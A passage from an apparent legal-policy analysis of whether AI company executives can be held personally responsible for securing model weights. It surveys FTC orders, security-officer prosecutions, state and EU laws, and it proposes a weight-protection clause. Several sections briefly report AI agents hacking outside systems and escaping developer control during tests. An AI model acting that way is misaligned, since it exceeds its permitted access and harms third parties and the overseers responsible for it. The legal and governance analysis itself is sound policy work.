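The FTC has not rejected personal orders either. In December 2025 it cancelled a Khan-era order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, on its own initiative because it thought the complaint had shown no violation. But that same month it refused to release Zuckerman from the SpyFone order. The count may also soon be out of date. In June 2026 Ferguson predicted that privacy cases would surge in the second half of the year, according to MLex's *Ferguson says FTC poised for jump in US privacy enforcement in late 2026* (2026).

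### Two cases against security officers

Outside the FTC, the two best-known US cases over corporate breaches targeted the people who ran security. One was Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the FTC about an earlier breach, hackers told Uber they had copied its data. They had taken records on about 57 million riders and drivers, and the FTC later cited this breach as a warning to Drizly.

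Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers who report flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC was still investigating Uber, but the company disclosed the breach only a year later, under a new chief executive.

A federal jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) and upheld both convictions.

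The second case concerned SolarWinds, whose network software Russian intelligence had secretly altered to get into its customers' systems. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of security. The SEC alleged that they had praised SolarWinds' security in public while, in internal messages and presentations, Brown and his colleagues described serious weaknesses.

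In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, rejecting the SEC's theory that the law on internal accounting controls also covers cybersecurity. But he let the SEC pursue fraud claims against the company and Brown over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. Brown paid nothing, but he had been a defendant for two years.

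Prosecutors accused Sullivan of hiding a breach, and the SEC accused Brown of misleading investors. Neither man faced charges merely because his company's security was poor. A security officer can avoid that kind of liability by telling the truth, even if the budget is too small to fix anything. Rellas could have avoided the main charge against him only by arranging reasonable security, because the charge was that he had failed to do so.

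The two jobs also have different powers. A security chief usually knows more about the company's weaknesses than anyone else there but depends on the chief executive for money and staff. If the law punishes only the security chief, the chief executive can save money by underfunding security without taking on the personal risk. In Sullivan's case, the chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, knew of the breach, and prosecutors did not charge him.

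The SolarWinds case gave security staff a reason to worry about putting warnings in writing, because the SEC used internal warnings as evidence. But a chief executive under a duty like Part VII needs written warnings to learn what must be fixed, and written answers to prove that he acted. Illuminate's annual certification falls to the CISO, so the personal risk is on an officer who has less control over spending than the chief executive.

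### What personal liability could add

In the usual economic argument, a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to make its managers careful, through pay, promotion and dismissal. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?*, pointed out that the worst a company can normally do to an employee is dismiss him, which may be too mild compared with the damage he can cause. Public penalties on the individual can then add deterrence.

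In security cases, the first step of the argument also often fails, because the company does not pay for most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and removes a 10% yearly risk of a breach that would cost customers $45 million and the company $5 million. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm a year but saves the company only $500,000, so a company that counts only its own losses will not buy it.

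A fine equal to the customers' losses would correct this, but the FTC could not fine Drizly for a first offence. Personal liability is an imprecise substitute for such a fine. The executive faces the penalty while the shareholders pay for the safeguards, so he may buy more safeguards than the risk justifies. He may also choose the ones that are easiest to show to an investigator.

### Evidence that liability changes conduct

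The clearest evidence on personal liability comes from company law. In 2001 Nevada changed its rules so that directors and officers of companies incorporated there would seldom owe damages unless they had acted dishonestly or knowingly broken the law. Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies with others before and after the change and found that the Nevada companies lost value. This suggests that investors, at least, thought personal liability had restrained managers.

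*What Happens in Nevada?* (Barzuza and Smith, 2014) found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30% to 40% more likely to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and those with something to hide may prefer Nevada, so the difference may partly reflect which companies incorporate there rather than a change in anyone's behaviour.

The evidence on executive certification is more mixed. In 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of large listed companies to swear to the accuracy of recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified by the deadline with those that did not, and found no detectable effect on the stock market. Investors apparently learned little from the signatures. The comparison cannot show whether executives checked their figures more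 carefully before signing.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) looked at conduct more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Managers can improve reported profits by adjusting accounting estimates or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study found that the use of accounting adjustments had been growing since 1987 and fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, while the use of business changes rose. Nobody can credit this shift to personal certification alone, because the Act changed many rules at once and the Enron scandal had already frightened managers.

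This substitution is the finding most likely to carry over to security. Part VII's test dates are easier to enforce than its call for suitable safeguards, so an executive worried about penalties would fund the tests first. A manager under pressure can also cut security spending, like research spending, without lowering this year's sales, so tougher accounting rules could make those cuts more tempting.

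Britain is a closer parallel, because since 2016 its banking regulators have assigned each senior manager specific responsibilities and can penalise those who fail to take reasonable steps. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2020), in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence of better conduct, since few firms would tell their regulator that its rules had not worked, but it does suggest that banks could tolerate such personal duties.

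Research on breaches has mostly studied what happens to executives afterwards. Banker and Feng (2019), in *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, found that chief information officers were 72% more likely to leave after a breach caused by deficient systems, but found no such effect for breaches caused by fraud or human error. Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, found that boards cut chief executives' bonuses after serious attacks but were no more likely to replace them.

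Together these results weaken Wilson's argument that boards and markets already hold chief executives accountable. Boards do react, but the technical officer is more likely to lose their job, even when the chief executive set the budget. An order like Drizly's would shift some of the risk to the chief executive, but neither study shows that this would reduce breaches.

### Side effects and security spending

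Personal risk can also change who takes a job and on what terms. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) covers more than 8,000 listed companies. Companies still filled their boards after 2002, as Slaughter's argument would predict, but premiums for directors' and officers' insurance doubled and directors' pay rose, especially at smaller companies. Boards came to include more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives, and fewer people who were still running a company. The Act also required more independent directors, which accounts for some of these changes.

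The evidence on security officers is thinner. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, which sells security products, 70% of security leaders said stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. A vendor's survey of opinions is weak evidence of how many have left. In the same year, the insurer Crum & Forster began selling liability cover designed for CISOs, so at least one insurer expected them to pay for protection.

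Insurance weakens a fine as a deterrent more than it weakens a duty to act, such as the one in Part VII, because an insurer may cover a manager's legal costs but cannot run his company's security program for him. This advantage depends on somebody checking whether the manager has carried out the duty. Rellas's order has no outside assessor, so paperwork produced mainly for self-protection is a bigger danger than resignations.

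None of these studies measured security or spending on it. The accounting results raise concerns about substitution and cost that also apply to security, but they can't be used to estimate how much more a chief executive would spend on protecting data if personally bound. Accountants can also discover false accounts years later, whereas poor security may go unnoticed if the company happens not to be breached.

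*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states that began requiring companies to report breaches at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. Those laws bind companies, so the result does not show what personal liability adds. The same method might provide a better test of personal liability if some states bound chief executives and others did not, but the FTC's few personal orders are too scattered for such a comparison.

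## Which laws could place the duty on a frontier AI chief executive

No federal statute makes the head of a frontier developer personally responsible for protecting model weights. The FTC could try to create such a duty through Section 5, as it did with Rellas, but it would be using a consumer law to protect something consumers do not own. Other laws require executives to sign a statement about security or approve safeguards before anything goes wrong. They were mostly written for banks, listed companies and European infrastructure.

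### A false claim about weight security

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to the public. It states on its website that its security stops organised criminals and corporate spies from stealing its model weights. In June, its internal auditors find that 400 employees can copy the weight files, and a test team copies a complete set to an outside server without setting off an alarm. The auditors tell the chief executive in writing that the statement is wrong. He leaves it up and postpones the repairs until after the next product launch, and so far no thief has taken anything.

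The FTC would start with deception, because that charge does not require a theft. In 2002 it charged Microsoft with overstating the security of Passport, an online login service, without alleging a breach. Microsoft settled and accepted a twenty-year order requiring a security program. In the hypothetical, the claim is specific and the company's own auditors contradicted it, so proving it false would be the easy part of the case. If the website had said only that the company "aims to" stop such attackers, this would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that the company was making no serious effort.

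The weak point is materiality, because a statement is legally deceptive only if it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can rebut the presumption. Drizly's assurances concerned its customers' own data, whereas a chatbot subscriber has probably never read a policy on weight security, and the chatbot works as well after the weights are stolen as before.

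Business customers would help the FTC's case, since it can treat them as consumers too. A company that has paid for a version of the model trained on its own documents has good reason to care who can copy the weights, because the weights may retain some of the text. The case would be stronger still if the developer's sales staff had repeated the claim to such customers.

A charge of unfairness would be much weaker, since a theft of weights injures the developer first and consumers only indirectly. Customers might suffer if the model had memorised personal information that the thief could extract. Members of the public might suffer if criminals used the stolen model for fraud, but the FTC would have to trace that harm through the decisions of the thief and the fraudsters to a particular gap in the developer's security, and before a theft it could only predict each of those steps.

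Weighing the injury against the savings would also be harder than at Drizly, where the missing measures would have cost little. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weight files is also cheap, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service is expensive and slows research. An unfairness charge would therefore be safest if the FTC confined it to basic precautions.

The FTC would have little trouble proving that the chief executive had authority over the company's security. It had to infer Rellas's authority largely from the senior staff he had hired, but frontier developers have published who makes these decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, gave final decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates, including whether to accept the risk that remained after safeguards. An internal group assessed the safeguards, including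 security controls, and advised him, and the board could reverse his decisions. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the company had met the security standard required for a model. Developers revise these policies often, so an investigator would need the version in force when the company made its claim.

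An executive who had designated someone else could argue that the other person made the decision. He would probably lose, because he chose that person and could overrule them, and the D.C. Circuit refused in POM to limit liability to whoever has the final say. Deciding whom to name is harder at Google, where AI development is one part of a much larger business. The FTC would have to name the head of the AI division, the head of the whole company, or both.

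The evidence of knowledge is far stronger in the hypothetical than in Drizly, because this executive was told in writing about a specific failure and chose not to fix it. The FTC may not need that evidence for an order about conduct, but it would answer one of Wilson's objections to naming Rellas. The audit would be hard to obtain, because companies often commission security reviews through their lawyers and then claim that the report is privileged, meaning they can keep it confidential as legal advice. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, though, so the FTC could still ask the executive under oath how many people could copy the weights and when he found out.

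The FTC could readily obtain an order against further false claims. A personal duty to protect weights goes further, because it would require the executive to take security measures as well as stop making false claims. Microsoft's settlement is a precedent for answering a false claim with a security program, though no court reviewed it and it bound no individual. The duty would relate more closely to the violation than Part VII does, since it would cover the same kind of asset that the executive had misdescribed. The FTC could also argue that the executive might move to another of the few frontier developers.

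The FTC would find it much harder to make the chief executive pay. Even under its remaining narrow powers to recover money, it would have to calculate how much customers lost, although they received the working chatbot they paid for.

If a developer publishes nothing about its weight security, the FTC has no claim to test. Section 5 alone therefore gives developers a reason to say nothing, and a cautious lawyer would advise a company to delete its security statements before fixing its security. California has since limited that option.

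### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC is already using Section 5 to examine frontier developers. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened an investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says that a senior official called the inquiry industry-wide and said the agency would compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI models.

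The inquiry concerns unfair and deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm to consumers from AI systems that escape their developers' control, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. The FTC had taken its first steps before that disclosure. In 2023, it had also sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its security practices, asking how the company handled personal data and developed its models.

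On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to about 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. An investigator in the hypothetical case would want the same documents, because the marketing materials would contain the claim and the safeguarding documents might contain the audit.

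Nothing public suggests, however, that the FTC is asking about theft of weights. The incidents in the news involve what models did to other people's systems. A developer can have excellent defences against theft and still lose control of an agent during a test, so findings about one problem would be little evidence about the other.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and a spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November the FTC had not named the executives, set a public date or announced any action against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As far as is publicly known, the executives are witnesses, and the FTC has not disclosed whether it regards any of them as a possible defendant.

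Their testimony could still decide that question. If the FTC asks these executives who approved a safeguard and who saw a warning, it will have evidence of authority and knowledge that it lacked, or at least did not mention, when it charged Rellas.

At a Reuters event in September, Ferguson compared AI agents to tools and suggested that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone had told it to do. That reasoning places responsibility on whoever gave the instruction. It is harder to apply to a theft of weights, where an outsider commits the crime and the developer, though careless with security, is also a victim.

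The agency's membership may soon change, but its approach probably won't. President Trump has nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, to join the two Republicans now in office (Appel, 2026, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*). At his confirmation hearing, he promised more cases about deceptive pricing (Boursorama, *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*). The agency has been most willing to name individuals in such cases. In August 2026, it settled with a car dealership's owner and several key employees over undisclosed fees, and sued the officers of a credit-repair business, according to a law firm's newsletter, the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (August 25, 2026)* (2026).

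State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* described the suit as one of several over AI safety. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said his investigators were examining what OpenAI's executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and how far they were involved. But the criminal penalties he wants legislators to add would fall on corporations, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. These penalties include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and, in some cases, suspension of the business.

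### California's attempt to require a signature

State legislators have written rules specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance each year. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed reasonable protections against unauthorised access to the model, including by sophisticated attackers.

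Earlier drafts required the officer to certify compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Critics in the technology industry warned that founders and engineers could go to prison over an honest mistake about what a model might do. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, but in August 2024 he accepted amendments that removed the perjury clause and the new agency. The amended bill required the officer to sign a statement to the attorney general instead, and it contained no criminal penalties.

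The amendment mattered less for careless executives than for dishonest ones. Prosecutors could have charged the chief executive in the hypothetical with perjury if he had signed after reading the audit. They could not have charged someone like Rellas, whom the FTC accused of failing to organise security, not of lying about it under oath. The part of the bill that was useful for careless officers survived the amendment. It required the statement to describe how the signer had checked compliance and what material they had reviewed, which gave officers a reason to carry out some checks.

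SB 1047 would still have let a chief executive leave the signature to the chief technology officer, and its penalties would have applied to the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. His objection was not about personal responsibility, so the veto is poor evidence that a signature requirement could not pass.

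### The state laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

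SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by publishing a modest framework and following it. But the developer must now describe its defences, and others can then compare that description with its actual defences.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework. This ban fits the hypothetical better than Section 5 does, because California would not have to prove that any consumer cared about weight security. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception would not apply from June onwards, because of the written warning to the chief executive. If the false statement appeared only in an advertisement and did not concern the framework, a separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply instead.

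SB 53 also makes it harder for executives to remain ignorant. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an engineer used this channel to warn that hundreds of people could copy the weights, the chief executive would normally receive the warning within three months.

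The penalty, however, falls on the company alone. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a business with $500 million or more in revenue. Theft of weights also counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen without such harm might not have to tell the state under this part of the law.

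New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law, and they amended it in 2026. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The developer pays the penalty, as in California. Illinois's frontier-AI measure, SB 315, would differ on this point only if its penalties applied to a named officer as well as the company.

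### Certification in finance

Financial regulators have more experience with requiring executives to sign personally. New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to file a cybersecurity statement by 15 April each year, signed by the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer. They either certify that the firm materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules in the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. If it did not, they must identify the failures and say when the firm will fix them. The firm must have records that support its answer and keep them for five years.

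The New York rule sensibly offers a choice between two forms, which the Drizly order does not. An executive whose board had refused to pay for security could acknowledge the failure and describe what was needed. That would not excuse the firm, but it would alert the regulator without forcing the executive to lie or resign. Because the security chief also signs, the chief executive would find it harder to overrule a warning quietly.

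The department has punished false certification, but by fining firms. In 2021 National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, agreed to pay $3 million after the department found that it had wrongly certified compliance while some of its systems lacked multifactor authentication. The department did not introduce the double signature until 2023. The rule could be copied fairly easily for weight security, but as the department has used it, the signature works mainly by making the executive look into the subject.

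The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over what it discloses. Under a separate criminal provision, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements faces up to a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the officer acted wilfully.

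This law could soon apply to the head of a frontier developer. On 26 October 2026, the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, Anthropic filed publicly to list its shares. Infobae noted that the filing warned of disproportionate government scrutiny. Once a company is listed, SEC rules adopted in 2023 require its annual report to describe how it manages material cybersecurity risks. The chief executive in the hypothetical would face serious legal risk if that description repeated the false claim about weights and he certified the report.

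Materiality would be much easier to establish under Sarbanes-Oxley than under Section 5, because investors have an obvious interest in whether thieves can copy the asset a company's revenue depends on, even if chatbot users do not. But Sarbanes-Oxley requires honest reporting, not good security. A developer that admitted in its annual report that a determined criminal could steal its weights would have complied, at least on that point. The law also does nothing about a developer that stays private, and Judge Engelmayer's decision in SolarWinds suggests that courts may not let the rules on accounting controls be stretched to cover cybersecurity.

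### Management duties in Europe

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that member states had to adopt into national law by October 2024, requires more from managers than a signature. It covers "essential" and "important" organisations in listed sectors such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Their management bodies must approve cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Member states must ensure that managers can be held liable when the organisation breaks the rules on those measures.

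If earlier orders have failed, regulators of essential organisations can also seek a temporary ban on the chief executive exercising managerial functions there, a power the FTC lacks. The ban lasts until the organisation fixes the problem. This would give an executive who has underfunded security a strong reason to spend more on it, whereas a fine might cost him nothing if the company reimbursed him.

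It is unclear whether NIS2 covers frontier developers. Its sectors include cloud computing and data centres but not AI development itself. A developer that lets customers run its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, but that is open to dispute. Coverage also depends partly on where in Europe the company has its main establishment, and national laws differ on how far managers are personally liable.

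The EU's AI Act is clearer about weights. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. But it fines the company and creates no duty for its managers. The personal duty comes from NIS2, and would apply to a chief executive only if that law covered his company.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

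In the United States, several heads of frontier developers have personally signed a non-binding security document. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and its chief executive did not sign.

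Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models through internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The controls concern the models' capabilities and behaviour, and are meant to ensure, for example, that a model does not hack other systems. The commitments, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, do not mention protecting weights from theft.

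An auditor who examined a developer's cybersecurity might look at weight protection, but the accord does not require it. The accord also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at a hearing the next day that a company could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

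Blumenthal was right that nobody can enforce the accord as a contract or a law. Section 5 might give it some force indirectly, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. The accord's reference to building trust "with customers and the public" slightly strengthens that argument. If a developer advertised that it had the accord's independent audits but had never hired an auditor, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case. It would have nothing to enforce on weight security, because the signatories promised nothing specific about it.

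The federal government also has a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models, but it has not published the terms. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that submitted models would stay in high-security environments during a 30-day review, with detailed logs of who had access. These conditions would protect weights directly, but only during the review, and no reported term places a duty on a chief executive.

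Two legislative efforts would create binding duties. The first is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's summary, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and the developer did not adopt reasonable safeguards. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison.

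His description may go further than the bill. The summary refers to developers and operators, and when the developer is a company, prosecutors would still need a basis for charging its chief executive. The bill also doesn't penalize poor security. If one developer's agent broke into a rival's network and copied its weights, the first developer could be liable, but the rival would not be liable for guarding its weights badly. The bill was still pending on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

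The second effort is more relevant to weight security than the first, but the reported plan would bind companies, not individuals. According to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. Reasonable steps might include protecting weights, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The plan would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, it could weaken California's and New York's rules without adding a personal duty.

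Neither proposal is likely to become law soon. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. Murphy will therefore be better placed to revive his bill, but Trump could still veto it, and he has said that existing law gives the government adequate tools.

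### The routes compared

The table shows whom each measure binds and what an enforcer would have to prove. The Section 5 entry covers an order about the executive's future conduct, which the FTC would probably seek in the hypothetical.

| Measure | Person bound | Trigger | What an enforcer must prove | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 (deception) | The company, and an executive whom the FTC names | A misleading claim, with or without a theft | The claim was material and misleading, and the executive took part or had authority to control | An order about conduct, then civil penalties for breaking it |
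| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, with a senior officer's signature | Training a covered model, then a yearly statement | The developer broke the law's requirements | Civil penalties on the developer |
| California SB 53 | The large developer | Failing to publish or follow a framework, or a false statement about it | The failure, or a materially false statement outside the good-faith exception | Up to $1 million per violation, on the developer |
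| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The large developer | Similar failures, or late reporting of an incident | The developer's violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat, on the developer |
| New York financial cybersecurity rule | The firm, with signatures from its top executive and security chief | The filing due each April | The firm did not comply, or lacked support for its certification | Penalties, in practice on the firm |
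| Sarbanes-Oxley (criminal provision) | The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company | Certifying a periodic report | The officer knew that the report did not meet the legal requirements | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
| EU NIS2 directive | The organisation and its management body | Failing to approve or oversee adequate security | A breach of the security rules, and whatever national law requires for personal liability | Fines on the organisation, liability for managers, and a possible temporary ban |
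| White House accord | Nobody, in law | None | Nothing | None |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (pending) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | For developers, missing safeguards and reason to know that the agent could hack | Civil and criminal liability |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal (under discussion) | AI developers | A demand from the commerce secretary | Not settled | Not settled |

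Sarbanes-Oxley carries the heaviest personal penalty, but it punishes false reports and lets the company decide how much security to have. NIS2 makes managers answerable for security itself, but may not cover frontier developers. SB 53 names model weights and covers frontier developers, but has no penalty for individuals. Each of these features already exists in law, so a legislature could combine them without inventing new ones.

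New York is in the best position to combine personal certification with oversight of frontier developers. Its Department of Financial Services already runs a yearly cybersecurity certification, and the RAISE Act gives the same department an office to oversee frontier developers. Legislators could require a developer's chief executive and security chief to certify each year that the company is following its published measures for protecting weights, or to admit that it is not. They could add a personal penalty for knowingly signing a false certification. The department has handled similar certifications for years, but it would need specialists who understand how developers store and run their models.

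Such a law would bind the executive sooner than Section 5, because it would require a signed certification before any breach or investigation. It would also apply equally to the heads of all large developers, which would avoid the complaint Chopra made about Facebook, that the government pursued only the leaders of small companies. But the duty would attach to the job, so a chief executive who left after a bad year would hand the next certification to a successor and could start again at a developer below the revenue threshold. Only an order against the individual, like the one against Rellas, could still bind the executive there.

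## What a personal duty to protect model weights would have to say

Part VII of the Drizly order would not protect model weights even if it named the head of a frontier developer. It covers only consumer information, and only at businesses that meet its 25,000-consumer threshold. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and sells nothing to the public would probably fall outside it. The FTC could argue that the training data contained millions of people's names, but the laboratory would answer that it had taken them from websites, not from consumers. Even if the FTC won, the chief executive would have to protect only the names, not the weights.

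A company with a popular chatbot would easily pass the threshold. Its chief executive would have to make sure it protected users' email addresses and conversations, but would have no duty to protect the weights. The weights might get some incidental protection, because the yearly penetration test covers the company's whole network. But the risk assessment concerns only consumer information, so the company could complete it honestly without asking who can copy the weights.

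Most published plans for protecting weights place duties on companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four approaches for AI. The strictest would give a federal body the power to inspect developers, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations, but the penalties would fall on the developer. Mitch and colleagues warned that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out, and both criticisms would also apply to a personal duty. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to personal accountability because it required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement. The clause developed here is an original adaptation of Part VII, so it has not been tried in practice and no one has published criticism of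 it.

### What to protect, and from when

The clause should cover only the weights, not the techniques a developer uses to train them. Stolen techniques can help a rival build its own model, but they are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on a technique in a short conversation or pick it up by glancing at a screen. Weights are files, so a company can count the copies, restrict access to them and notice when a very large one is sent outside its network. An executive can fairly answer for those files, but nobody can answer for every conversation among engineers. The clause should include backups, altered versions and the unfinished versions that developers save during training, because a thief could take any of these.

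The duty should end for a model once the developer publishes its weights, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. An executive who finds security too expensive could therefore escape the duty by publishing the weights. A clause about theft cannot settle whether a company may publish a dangerous model.

The trigger for the duty could be revenue, training compute or the model's capability. Revenue would miss a new laboratory that has none. Capability is the most direct measure of danger, but a developer learns it by testing a model that already exists, and by then someone may have copied the weights. Compute is a cruder measure, and it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The clause could therefore use California's figure of 10^26 operations for planned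 training, and also cover any smaller model that tests show to be dangerous. It should also apply to a company that acquires such weights without training them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes a sensible exception. Signatories need not apply the code's security commitment to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. But a model that is weaker overall could still be better at designing a pathogen, so the comparison should cover each dangerous capability separately.

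### Whom to bind, and for how long

Part VII binds Rellas as majority owner, chief executive or senior officer responsible for security. A duty to protect model weights could sensibly drop the last category and add anyone who controls most of the votes. A head of security knows the systems best but usually cannot set the budget or delay a training run, whereas a founder who controls most of the votes can do both, even if her title is chief scientist.

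The EU code instead expects signatories to make the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks, and to have another executive, who runs neither, monitor them. This gives the monitor less reason to overlook a problem that would delay a launch. The arrangement could work alongside a personal duty on the chief executive, who would choose these executives and be responsible for the result.

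A personal duty could last ten years, as in the Drizly order, because an executive may lead several developers in that time. A list of security measures could be out of date within two years, so a regulator could revise it annually. Rellas's duties under Part VII also end at a company on the day he leaves. That is too abrupt for model weights, because a departing chief executive may know of weaknesses that a successor does not. The clause should require a written handover.

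### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from the research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level could probably stop | Examples of what RAND would expect |
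|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, single sign-on, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
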